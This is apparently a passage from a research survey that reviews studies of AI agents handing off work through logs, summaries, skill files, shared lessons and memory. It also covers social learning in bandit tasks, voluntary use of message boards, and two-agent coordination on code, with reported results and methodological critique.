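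A successor then received the files as they stood. In three of the four conditions it also received a record of the earlier work, which was the full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note. The structured note had fixed fields for changed files, test results, what was still uncertain and what might need undoing. The first agent's model wrote the summaries and notes from that agent's log before any successor began. In the table, an event is one action or one result.

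| Successor | Measure | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Solved (%) | 46.4 | 52.5 | 51.4 | 50.8 |
| | Median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Solved (%) | 42.5 | 49.2 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| | Median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral Small 2 | Solved (%) | 34.3 | 49.2 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| | Median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

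Every kind of record saved the successor a lot of work. The gains in solved tasks were smaller, and for the summaries and notes they were statistically significant only with Devstral. The full log did best throughout. It made the first prompt about nine times as long as a note did, but it still reduced the total number of tokens the successor processed by 50% to 59%, because the successor needed far fewer steps.

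The percentages make the successors look more capable than they were. In 61 of the 181 jobs, the first agent had already fixed the fault, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it again. Of the 110 jobs that still needed finishing, successors with only the files solved 14% to 24%, and the best kind of record raised this to 24% to 28%.

Records were especially useful after a failed test, when the files contained a changed function but didn't show which test had failed or why the agent had made the change. At these points, the best record let Qwen finish four more jobs out of 31, and Devstral six more. The instructions told every successor to check the record against the files, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mistaken note would harm a successor that trusted it more.

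### Ten design tasks and seven conditions

A successor that finishes someone else's repair usually has little reason to reconsider the approach. A team that designs something from scratch does, and there an earlier team's papers may get in the way. Vigraham (2026), in *When Context Hurts*, studied this with teams of five agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different personas, which worked separately and then combined their results. One team worked on a design task. A second team got the same task and, in most conditions, a text that the prompt introduced as the work of a previous team. There were seven conditions:

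- the full transcript of the first team's deliberations
- a list of the tradeoffs it had considered, with options and reasons
- a polished design document, written by a language model
- only the alternatives that the first team had rejected
- only its final code
- an unrelated technical document
- no added text

Each of the ten tasks had 20 trials per condition. Including a preliminary survey and a follow-up experiment, there were over 2,700 runs. Vigraham had listed five to ten known tradeoffs for each task. For a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can send, they included the choice of algorithm and whether to build the component or reuse an existing one. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 read each team's record and marked the tradeoffs the team had discussed. Coverage is the share of listed tradeoffs that it marked.

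The table shows the coverage without added text and the change each text caused. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes (p < 0.05).

| Task | No text | Unrelated text | Rejected options | Tradeoff list | Design document | Code | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limiter | 0.033 | +0.358* | +0.667* | +0.175* | +0.158* | +0.333* | +0.558* |
| Message broker | 0.281 | +0.006 | +0.025 | +0.013 | −0.081 | −0.013 | −0.050 |
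| Task queue | 0.308 | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.150* | −0.092 | −0.100* | −0.075 |
| Distributed scheduler | 0.310 | −0.045 | −0.035 | −0.005 | −0.070 | −0.080 | −0.130* |
| Machine-learning pipeline | 0.356 | +0.087 | −0.050 | +0.075 | −0.062 | −0.100* | −0.125* |
| Network congestion control | 0.400 | +0.025 | +0.019 | −0.062 | −0.044 | −0.144* | −0.106 |
| Database engine | 0.406 | −0.019 | +0.044 | +0.050 | −0.100* | −0.013 | −0.138* |
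| Video streaming | 0.406 | +0.137 | +0.037 | −0.050 | −0.044 | −0.056 | −0.131* |
| Kubernetes operator | 0.475 | −0.006 | −0.044 | −0.119 | −0.150* | −0.150* | −0.219* |
| LRU cache | 0.540 | −0.020 | +0.030 | −0.080 | −0.010 | −0.050 | −0.060 |

Transcripts raised coverage on the rate limiter from 0.033 to 0.592, but cut it from 0.475 to 0.256 on the Kubernetes operator, a program that manages other software on a cluster of machines. Every text helped on the rate limiter, while the other nine tasks had one significant gain and eleven significant losses, all from transcripts, code or design documents. With 60 comparisons, about three would look significant by chance, so individual results should be read with some caution, but the losses are too many and too consistent to be due to chance.

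Vigraham explains both effects by anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information just received. The rate limiter has a standard solution, the token bucket, in which each user receives tokens at a steady rate and uses one per request. Teams without added text simply built it. A text that mentions other options counteracts this habit and starts a discussion. Kubernetes teams already consider several approaches, so a text that presents one in detail leads them to favour it over the others.

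This fits the differences between the texts fairly well. A list of rejected options, which names alternatives without recommending any, changed coverage by only +0.003 on average over the nine tasks other than the rate limiter, compared with −0.078 for code and −0.115 for transcripts. Vigraham calls code the strongest anchor because it is a complete solution, but by these averages the transcripts narrowed the discussion more.

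The unrelated document controlled for the effect of adding any text. On the nine other tasks it made little difference (+0.020 on average, none significant), which suggests that the losses came from what the first team had written. Length might still explain part of them if the transcripts were much longer. On the rate limiter, however, the unrelated document raised coverage by 0.358, more than the tradeoff list or the design document. It can't have done this by describing alternatives to the token bucket. Vigraham suggests that it weakened the model's default by taking up context or lowering its confidence. Another possibility is that the prompt also presented this document as a previous team's work, and that this was enough to make the agents discuss their choices.

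### How much rests on the rate limiter

For each task, Vigraham compared the coverage without added text with the largest gain that any text produced. The correlation was −0.82, so texts appeared to help most where teams explored least on their own. The practical advice is to run one trial without text, then to add material such as rejected options if coverage is below 0.1, or to leave out relevant material if it is above 0.3.

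This correlation depends heavily on one task, the rate limiter. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.23, and the correlation for transcripts alone weakens from −0.83 to −0.29. With nine tasks, correlations this weak can't be distinguished from zero. The rate limiter is also the only task with a coverage below 0.28, so the advice about tasks below 0.1 comes from a single example. It is an awkward example too, because Vigraham had to adjust its list of tradeoffs after the original labels didn't match the agents' wording.

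Some of the correlation would appear even if texts had no effect. Let $B$ be a task's measured coverage without a text and $A$ its coverage with one. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(B,\, A - B) = \mathrm{Cov}(B, A) - \mathrm{Var}(B).$$

A text can seem harmful because $B$ came out too high by chance, or helpful because it came out too low. When Vigraham repeated the experiment on the LRU cache (a store that discards its least recently used item when full), coverage without a text was 0.440 instead of 0.540, and the effect of the first team's code went from lowering coverage by 0.050 to raising it by 0.090.

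The follow-up experiment tried to create the rate limiter's situation artificially. Vigraham told teams designing a distributed scheduler to follow a standard approach, and in the most extreme version gave them a code skeleton to extend. Without texts from earlier teams, coverage fell from 0.275 to 0.105, and none of those texts restored it. Transcripts lowered it by a further 0.055. Across all eight versions of the experiment's two tasks, the correlation was −0.067. Vigraham concludes that texts can disrupt a habit from training but can't override an instruction. That is plausible, but the result would look the same if the rate limiter were just an unusual task.

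Coverage also measures only how widely a team discussed the problem, not how good its design is or whether its code works. A Kubernetes team that reads a transcript and discusses fewer tradeoffs may have been misled, or it may have accepted sound decisions without debating them, which is often the purpose of a handover. Vigraham acknowledges this limit and expects the harm to be confined to design work. For a half-finished repair, the savings reported in *Handoff Debt* are the better guide.

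### Steps a skill file leaves out

In the first team's papers, the reader was as capable as the writer. But people and companies often write skill files for the strongest models and then also use them with cheaper ones. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a weaker agent gets a file that works for a strong one. The tasks were spreadsheet jobs, questions about old US Treasury documents, and data analysis. The original files helped the strong agents on every kind of task. Anthropic's spreadsheet file, for example, raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.0% to 67.5%. The table shows the percentage of tasks that weaker agents solved.

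| Tasks | Student | No skill file | Original file | Adapted file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| Spreadsheets | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |
| Treasury documents | GPT-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| Treasury documents | GPT-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| Data analysis | GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 |
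| Data analysis | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| Data analysis | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 |

In six of the eight rows, the original file did more harm than good. Lan and colleagues attribute this to steps that the file doesn't mention, which a strong agent fills in. After editing a workbook, GPT-5.4 reopened it and read the cells that the user had asked about. GPT-4.1-mini ran the recalculation script from the file, saw that it reported no errors, and stopped. In one case the workbook contained no formulas, so the script had no errors to find. In another, the agent checked only that the output file existed.

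To adapt a file, their system works as follows:

1. The strong agent solves a set of training tasks with the original file, and the weak agent attempts the same tasks.
2. A language model turns both logs into lists of labelled steps, such as preparing, executing, checking and saving.
3. A second model compares the lists and looks for steps that the weak agent left out, did badly, did in the wrong order or shouldn't have taken. It then groups the problems that recur across tasks.
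4. A third model edits the file to address them, and the weak agent tries again.

After up to six rounds, the system keeps the version that did best on a separate set of tasks. One new passage in the spreadsheet skill file requires the agent to reopen the saved workbook, check particular cells against the request and go back to editing if any are wrong.

Missing steps are probably only part of the explanation. Lan and colleagues also measured how far the weak agent's procedure differed from the strong one's. They aligned the two lists of steps to give the lowest total penalty, counting 1 for each step without a partner and less for an imperfect match, and divided that total by the number of steps in both lists. With the original spreadsheet file, GPT-5.4-mini's procedure became more like the strong agent's, as the distance fell from 0.227 to 0.111, but its success rate dropped from 48.0%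 to 39.5%. The few remaining differences may have been the ones that mattered, or the file itself may have contained bad advice. It required formulas for every calculation, even though some users had asked for fixed values, and the adapted version made this rule depend on the request.

GPT-5.4 also improved, solving 76.5% and 81.3% of the spreadsheet tasks with the files adapted for the two weaker GPT models, up from 67.5%. Lan and colleagues think this is because strong agents perform the unstated steps inconsistently. The improvement also means that some of the benefit came from making the file better in general. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did only 2.7 points better with the adapted file than with none, presumably because it couldn't carry out the steps even when the file stated them.

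### What makes a good author

Human experts can write very useful skill files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 professional tasks, and files that people had chosen or written raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), which pretraining covers better. But *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark, such files worsened results on 16 of 84 tasks, one of them by 39.3 points. The worst losses came when the model could already do the task well and the file contradicted its approach.

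Agents were much worse at writing skill files. Three strong agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, first wrote skill files for the tasks and then attempted the tasks with no other skill files. They scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did without any file. Sometimes the agent never opened the file it had written, sometimes writing it used up effort that the task needed, and sometimes the file presented errors as fact.

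These agents wrote their files before finding out whether the advice worked. In *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a system learns from attempts instead. It compares an agent's successful runs with similar failed ones, drafts a file and tests it on tasks that the agent has already tried without it. A draft's score is

$$G = n_{\text{repaired}} - n_{\text{broken}},$$

the number of failures that it turned into successes minus the number of successes that it turned into failures. Over several rounds of revision, the system keeps the draft with the highest $G$, and if even that one doesn't gain enough, it uses no file. The testing is essential because revision is unreliable. By the eighth round, the newest draft was on average 3.1 points worse than no file. On new tasks, the chosen files raised the average score of all eight models in the study, by between 3.3 and 10.1 points.

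Ma and colleagues then had six models use each other's files on four kinds of task. Of the 120 cross-model comparisons, 42% showed a gain of more than five points and 30% showed a loss. The 70% without a loss is an inflated figure, because rejected files were counted as empty ones, which can't lower a score. The strongest models did not write the best files. On household tasks in a text-based simulation, the most useful files on average came from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

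*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) found both benefits and risks in having small models write skill files. In this system, one agent attempts training tasks, and a second records recurring errors and successful strategies in a set of wiki pages. A third uses these pages to propose a change to a skill file. The system accepts the change only if it raises the score on a validation set. The pages also record rejected changes so that the system can avoid repeating them. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that Gemini 3.5 Flash solved with skill files by different authors.

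| Author of the skill file | Mathematics | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 33.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 67.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 73.9 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.6 | 76.6 |

In mathematics, a file written by a model with about 4 billion weights helped Gemini nearly as much as Gemini's own file did. But the small model probably did not teach Gemini much mathematics. Without a file, all five models in the study scored between 28% and 34%, although their abilities differ greatly. Something other than mathematical ability, such as how they approached the questions, may have limited all their scores, and a small model could find a fix for that by trial and error.

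On spreadsheet tasks, the skill file written by the same small model badly hurt Gemini's performance. The file included workarounds for the small model's own weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line. These helped the small model avoid mistakes but stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts. The file also called for many separate checks, which could use up all of Gemini's permitted steps before it finished.

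Writing a good procedure and following one are also different skills. Qwen-3.5-4B wrote a file for the Treasury documents that lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5%, because the model lost track of the search instructions in long documents. The same file raised Qwen-3.6-27B's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. A writer's own results with a file are therefore a poor guide to its value for others. The safest test is to try the file on the model that will use it, as Lan and colleagues' system does, but a writer can't do this when the reader is unknown.

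### Lessons within a team

Agents that work on the same problem at the same time can also leave notes for one another. In *Lessons Learned* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), three small coding models tried to make programs run faster. Each wrote a new version, and the system compiled, tested and timed it. The model then added a short lesson to a shared pool, explaining why the change had worked or failed. In the next round, every model read a selection of the lessons before trying again. The system chose half of them for the speed-up they described and half for their relevance to the original program. It lowered a lesson's ranking if models that used it didn't achieve the speed-up it described.

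On 60 scientific programs, the team of three models made ordinary code run 2.16 times as fast on average, compared with 1.72 times for the much larger GPT-4o. For parallel code, which can run on several processor cores at once, the figures were 3.46 and 2.93. Liu and colleagues attribute this success to the lessons, but the team also beat GPT-4o without them, reaching 2.05 on ordinary code and 3.01 on parallel code. Most of the advantage on ordinary code therefore came from having the three models make repeated attempts and keeping the fastest correct result. The lessons helped more with parallel code, although randomly selected lessons worked as well (3.47) as carefully selected ones.

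Single cases show the lessons' effect on the search more clearly. One program computed a Fourier transform by a slow method. Some of the models tried the well-known fast algorithm but introduced subtle bugs, and they used their lessons to warn the others about these failures. The team settled on computing some repeated values in advance, which made the program 10.83 times as fast. The warnings kept the team from writing more broken code, but they may also have discouraged it from fixing an algorithm that could have been faster still.

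### Stored memory

The lessons in the pool concerned the problem at hand, but in a large store of experience, a search procedure has to find a relevant note written about a different task. Large collections of skill files present the same difficulty. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that good files help most when the prompt tells the agent to load them, less when the agent has to decide for itself, and even less when the experimenters mix in distracting files from a collection of 34,000.

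*XferAgent* (Li, Bai et al., 2026) compared six memory systems on 301 questions that require research and tool use. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, answered 48.2% correctly without memory. It scored lower with each of the five existing systems, between 41.9% and 47.5%. With the paper's own system it scored 52.2%, or 12 more correct answers than without memory. That system removes details of the original task from each note before sharing it, and records how well other agents did after reading the note. When the system did not use these results to rank notes, the agent scored 48.2%, the same as without memory.

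## When agents ask for help and whom they copy

XferAgent could rank a note by how well other agents had done with it. An agent working alongside peers usually has no such record, so it has to decide whether and when to consult a peer, and whose work to copy. Researchers have studied these decisions in people and other animals for decades, because copying can benefit each individual without making the group better off.

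### The copying dilemma

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, to explain the problem. Its environment changes from time to time, and the right behaviour depends on the environment's current state. Some snerdwumps investigate, which takes effort or carries risk, as when a rat tries an unknown food. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which in the simplest case takes no effort and carries no risk.

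Let $b$ be the benefit of behaving correctly, $c$ the share of it that an investigator loses to the cost of investigating, and $p$ the share of copiers in the population. In each generation, the environment is reshuffled with probability $u$. An investigator gains $b(1-c)$, whatever the others do. A copier gets behaviour that some investigator discovered $\tau$ generations ago, which is worth $b$ if no reshuffle has happened since and nothing on average if one has. Its expected gain is

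$$b\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty} p^{\tau-1}(1-p)(1-u)^{\tau} = \frac{b(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}.$$

Suppose $b = 10$, $c = 0.5$ and $u = 0.2$. Investigators gain 5. The first copier gains 8, because its information is only one generation old. As copying spreads, copiers' information gets older, and their gain falls to 5 when 75% of the animals copy and to 2.9 when 90% do. If natural selection favours whichever method does better, the population settles at 75% copiers. Every animal then gains 5 on average, the same as if none of them could copy.

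Later work showed how populations can avoid this paradox. According to *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, copying raises a population's average only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. One strategy that does better than copying alone or individual learning alone is to copy first and investigate only if the copied behaviour turns out badly.

Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, compared many more strategies by holding a computer tournament that had a first prize of €10,000 and attracted 104 entries. The simulated animals faced a "multi-armed bandit", which is like a slot machine with many levers, or arms. This one had 100 arms, each with its own payoff, which changed now and then. In each round, an animal could try an unfamiliar arm, observe an arm that another animal was using, or use an arm it already knew. Only using a known arm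 earned anything, and animals that earned more had more offspring.

The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing, although in the first stage 53% of all observations added nothing to the observer's stock of arms. Copying worked because the other animals used the best arm they knew, so an observer saw a selection of good ones. When the organisers removed this filter, copying did badly. The winner also trusted old information less. If an arm paid $v$ when the animal learned about it $i$ rounds ago, payoffs change with probability $\delta$ per round and the average arm pays $\bar{v}$, the arm's expected payoff now is

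$$v(1-\delta)^i + \bar{v}\,\bigl[1-(1-\delta)^i\bigr].$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average payoff of 2, an arm that paid 10 ten rounds ago is worth about 4.8 today.

The strategies that won against others tended to do worst when a whole population used them, because they relied on other animals to explore. A population of pure copiers got new behaviour only through copying errors, and its payoffs fell when the organisers turned these errors off.

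### Ten agents and 25 arms

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) adapts the tournament for language models. Ten agents running on the same model play a bandit with 25 arms for 100 rounds. Each arm has a fixed average payoff, but individual payoffs vary randomly around it. In each round, an agent may look at which arm one peer pulled in the previous round and the resulting payoff before pulling an arm itself. Each agent receives only its own payoffs and has no instructions to cooperate.

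Observing other agents uses tokens. An agent can write up to 4,096 tokens per round, including its reasoning, and unused tokens do not carry over. If it runs out while deciding whom to observe, it pulls no arm and earns nothing.

Because a group that can observe peers may also spend more, Jha and colleagues compare groups at equal cost. Let $J(\pi; C)$ be the average expected reward per agent in the last round before the whole group has spent $C$ tokens. The social advantage at matched cost is

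$$\Delta J(C) = J(\pi^{\text{soc}}; C) - J(\pi^{\text{solo}}; C),$$

where the agents in the first group can observe peers and those in the second can't. For example, suppose that the solo group spends 1 million tokens in 100 rounds and the social group spends 2 million. The solo group's round 100 is then compared with the social group's round 50. An agent that discovers a good arm pays for the search, and one that copies it pays only for looking and pulling. Since both groups have ten agents searching in parallel, a positive $\Delta J$ can't come from having more searchers.

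To check that peers had something to offer, the researchers first tested a hand-written rule that uses no language model. The solo version scores each arm by its average payoff so far plus a bonus, which is larger for arms it has seldom tried, and pulls the arm with the highest total. The social version first chooses a source $j$, either itself or a peer, with the highest value of

$$I_j = \frac{S_j + m_j}{N_j + 1} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log\left(\sum_k N_k + P\right)}{N_j + 1}}.$$

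Here $S_j$ is the total payoff the agent has seen from source $j$, $N_j$ is how often it has chosen that source, $m_j$ is a starting guess that slightly favours the agent itself, and $P$ is the number of agents. If the agent chooses a peer, it adds that peer's last arm and payoff to its own records, then pulls an arm as it would under the solo rule. Each agent's total payoff over 100 rounds was 25.68 higher than under the solo rule, mainly because the agents found good arms sooner.

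The language models got much less out of their peers. The table shows how the ability to observe changed their results.

| Model | Reward per round at matched cost | Total reward over 100 rounds | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-OSS's loss of reward per token is statistically significant. The estimates in the matched-cost column are also too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. By round 100, the solo rule had nearly caught up with even the hand-written social rule, which led by only 0.14 per pull, less than half the standard errors in the table. For Qwen and Ministral, the safest conclusion is that observing peers used many more tokens for little or no extra reward. GPT-OSS did worse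 on every measure.

### Good copies, poor results

GPT-OSS failed because its agents explored too little, not because they copied bad arms. In 93.2% of the cases where a comparison was possible, the copied arm had a higher average payoff than the best one the copier had found alone. But the group quickly settled on the first good arms and stopped trying others, so it used far fewer different arms than the solo group did and missed discoveries that would have given its members better arms to copy.

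Qwen's agents completed a pull in only 81.0% of rounds when they could observe peers, compared with 98.1% when they worked alone. In the other rounds, they ran out of tokens or gave an invalid answer.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Reserving half of each agent's tokens for the pull raised Qwen's completion rate by 19.5 percentage points. In another condition, they blocked observation in a random 15% of turns and made the agent pull an arm it had neither pulled nor observed, which led GPT-OSS to use more arms. But neither change made social groups reliably better than solo groups given the same treatment. Forced exploration raised Ministral's reward per round by 1.03 in solo groups but only 0.33 in social ones, where it also caused more missed pulls. The agents apparently also had trouble weighing their peers' findings against their own.

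People in laboratory experiments tend to make the opposite mistake, copying less than they should to maximize their earnings. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found this.

### Copying and revising skill files

An agent can improve a skill file it has copied, which it can't do with an arm. In their second set of experiments, Jha and colleagues had groups of five agents develop skill files for IFBench, a test in which each answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. The agents ran on two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise one of its files using a search program, retest a file, leave its files unchanged, or copy the file a peer had just used, along with its score on the training examples. The final measure was the share of 200 new questions on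 which the answer met every constraint.

At equal token use, the social groups were ahead of the solo agents by 0.14 ± 0.35 percentage points with GPT-OSS and 0.98 ± 0.85 with GLM. Neither difference is significant, but observing changed how the groups reached their final accuracy. GLM's agents copied in only 8% of rounds and were on average 1.3 points ahead over the run, though the solo agents had almost caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's agents copied in 36% of rounds and reached similar accuracy with a third fewer tokens. Part of that reduction came from the experiment's design, which required testing each new revision on 100 examples but didn't require this for a copied file.

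When each agent had exactly four opportunities to observe, GLM scored 2.4 points higher if they were spread over the run than if they all came in the first ten rounds. With the opportunities spread out, it also scored 3.0 points higher than the solo agents. Peers had little to offer early on. When all the opportunities came in the first ten rounds, 21% of the files agents copied were still the file every agent had started with, compared with 4% when the opportunities were spread out.

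Whom the agents copied mattered less. In another test, a program decided in each round whether an agent should revise its own file or copy a particular peer's. One version used the source rule from the bandit and another chose at random. Both used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than an automatic search without copying, and their final accuracy was within about one point of the search's. The rule had no clear advantage over random choice, possibly because copying had spread the same few good files and left the peers with nearly identical scores.

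All agents began with the same file, and Jha and colleagues also traced each final file back to the first revision it descended from. When GPT-OSS agents worked alone, their five final files descended from 4.83 different first revisions on average. When they could copy one another, all five descended from a single one. For GLM, the average fell from 5 to 2.33. The agents did build on each other's work, since 83% of GPT-OSS's final files and 57% of GLM's came from one agent copying another's file and revising it further. But a group that works from one early idea has fewer alternatives if that idea is flawed.

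This narrowing doesn't prove that the agents copied unwisely, because even random copying would probably eliminate most lineages in a group of five that copies so often. Human programmers converge too. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that half of all contest entries were nearly the same as the current leader's, with a similarity above 0.9 out of 1.

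### An optional message board

In these experiments, an agent could look at a peer's work without the peer doing anything, whereas getting help through messages requires one agent to write and another to read. In July 2026, agents in evaluations at OpenAI began messaging one another without being told to. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested which models communicate voluntarily and whether it helps them.

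Five copies of one model work in parallel, each in a private workspace. Each has to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. A function takes six numbers and returns one, but only three of the six inputs affect the result. The agent may choose a limited number of inputs for each function and see the outputs. It then writes a program that makes predictions for new inputs, with a score of

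$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \text{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Perfect predictions score 1, and always answering zero scores about 0.5. In one condition, the prompt adds a single sentence announcing a shared message board. It doesn't mention who else uses the board or ask the agent to post.

The next table shows the results for 13 models when all five agents had the same eight functions and could make eight queries per function.

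| Model | Score alone | Messages per group | Change with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.019 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0.0 | +0.014 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
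| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0.0 | +0.010 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0.0 | +0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0.0 | −0.021 |

Argon's average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it. If every function had the average score, mean squared error would fall from 0.59 to 0.06. Sol and Astra gained about 0.1 each, and the other ten models gained little or nothing. Models that did better alone tended to post more, but ability doesn't fully explain how much they posted. Without the board, Fable and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did almost as well as Argon, yet they posted about five messages to Argon's 28. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting, and they might communicate differently at a higher one.

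### Shared tasks and scarce queries

Research on people and animals predicts that individuals will turn to others when learning alone is hard and when the others' information is relevant to them. Eichhorn and colleagues tested both predictions on five of the models. They varied the number of queries per function (4, 8, 16 or 32) and the number of functions all five agents shared (0, 4 or 8). The agents didn't know which functions they shared.

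The four models that posted at all posted more, on average, when their agents shared functions. The agents seem to have tried the board first and continued only if it was useful. With 16 queries, Sol's agents posted about as many messages before first reading a peer's when they shared all their functions (3.6 per group) as when they shared none (3.4). After that, they posted another 31.8 messages if they shared all their functions and 7.7 if they shared none. In one group without shared functions, an agent answered a proposal to pool data by reporting that its values didn't match, then finished its work without posting again.

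The prediction about scarcity held only in part. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer queries, but Sol and Astra posted the most, and gained the most, with 8 or 16 queries. They gained little with 4, although pooling their data would have given them 20 observations of each shared function. With so few queries, they often asked for general advice and rarely requested specific data or noticed that they had the same functions. With 32 queries, the gains largely disappeared because an agent could manage alone. The experiment can't fully separate an agent's need for help from its peers' ability to provide it, since an agent with few queries also has peers with little to share.

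Agents were more likely to answer a request than to start communicating on their own. In another version, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and put a note from a fictitious agent in a shared folder, asking others to exchange data there. The instructions mentioned neither the folder nor any other agents. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every group with four or eight queries. No Luna agent replied, although 149 of the 150 came across the note. Some Fable agents considered the note irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

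### Planning before the queries run out

Fable's agents usually found an empty board, solved their functions alone and posted a summary at the end. With 16 or 32 queries and all functions shared, no peer read any of these posts. Astra's agents exchanged useful data, but often late. In one run that Eichhorn and colleagues describe, the agents first compared results after seven of their eight queries. They could still pool their results, but could hardly use them to decide what to query next.

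On the same functions, Argon's agents began by organising the search. One asked the others to hold their queries. They waited for its first results, then tested complementary points. Later, one agent proposed which inputs interact, two others developed models of those interactions, and an agent combined their work with the pooled data. Orders and requests for action made up 18% of Argon's statements, about twice the share in Astra's and Sol's.

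With eight queries, an agent can barely find out which three inputs matter, let alone what the function looks like. Five agents have forty queries between them, but if they choose points independently, copies of the same model may well test similar ones. Planning together lets them use a few queries to identify the relevant inputs and the rest where they are most informative.

But the evidence for this explanation comes from a few runs that the researchers read and from labels that GPT-6 Astra gave the messages, which no human checked. No experiment tested it by making Astra's agents plan earlier or Argon's agents report later. Argon may also be better at fitting a function once it has forty data points.

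### Why the board helped more than copying

The two studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. Jha and colleagues count every token against the group. On the message board, posting uses no queries and doesn't lower the score, although messages count towards a general token limit. Argon's gain is therefore not evidence of a social advantage at equal resource use. The gain might remain large if each message used queries or lowered the score, but the experiment doesn't show this.

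The kind of information shared also differs. If five agents contribute eight observations each, all forty help every agent that has the same function. By contrast, an agent that copies a peer's best arm or skill file replaces its own, and it learns little from copying the same one again. Jha and colleagues' bandit did let agents accumulate evidence about arms from their peers, as the hand-written rule did, but only one pull at a time.

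Copying also weakened the incentive to explore in the bandit. An agent that pulls an unknown arm forgoes a pull of the best arm it knows, so a good tip increases the reward it gives up by exploring. Queries to a hidden function, by contrast, only gather information. An agent that reads its peers' data gives up nothing by also making its own queries, so Rogers's dilemma hardly arises.

Finally, the bandit experiment used small open-weight models, while the large gains on the message board came from three of the strongest models from Google and OpenAI. The weaker models in the message-board study also gained almost nothing. Running Argon on the bandit or charging it for its messages would be informative. So would adding a peer with bad data, since none of the peers on the board had a reason to mislead, and agents can go along with wrong answers.

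### Two agents changing one program

Pooling data is a fairly easy way to cooperate, because correct observations from different agents can't conflict, whereas correct changes to a program can. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents coordinate such changes, using 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Two agents start with identical copies of a program, and each has to add a different feature. The features are compatible but usually affect the same code. The agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's files. At the end, a separate program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

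Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks where agents solved three, so the work can be split under these conditions. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

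Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps and made no significant difference to success, but they reduced merge conflicts, in which both agents change the same lines. Early planning was again associated with better results. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of the merges had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named more files and line numbers, and asked fewer questions per plan. Khatua and colleagues think that questions are a sign of trouble, which would explain why agents that ask more don't do better.

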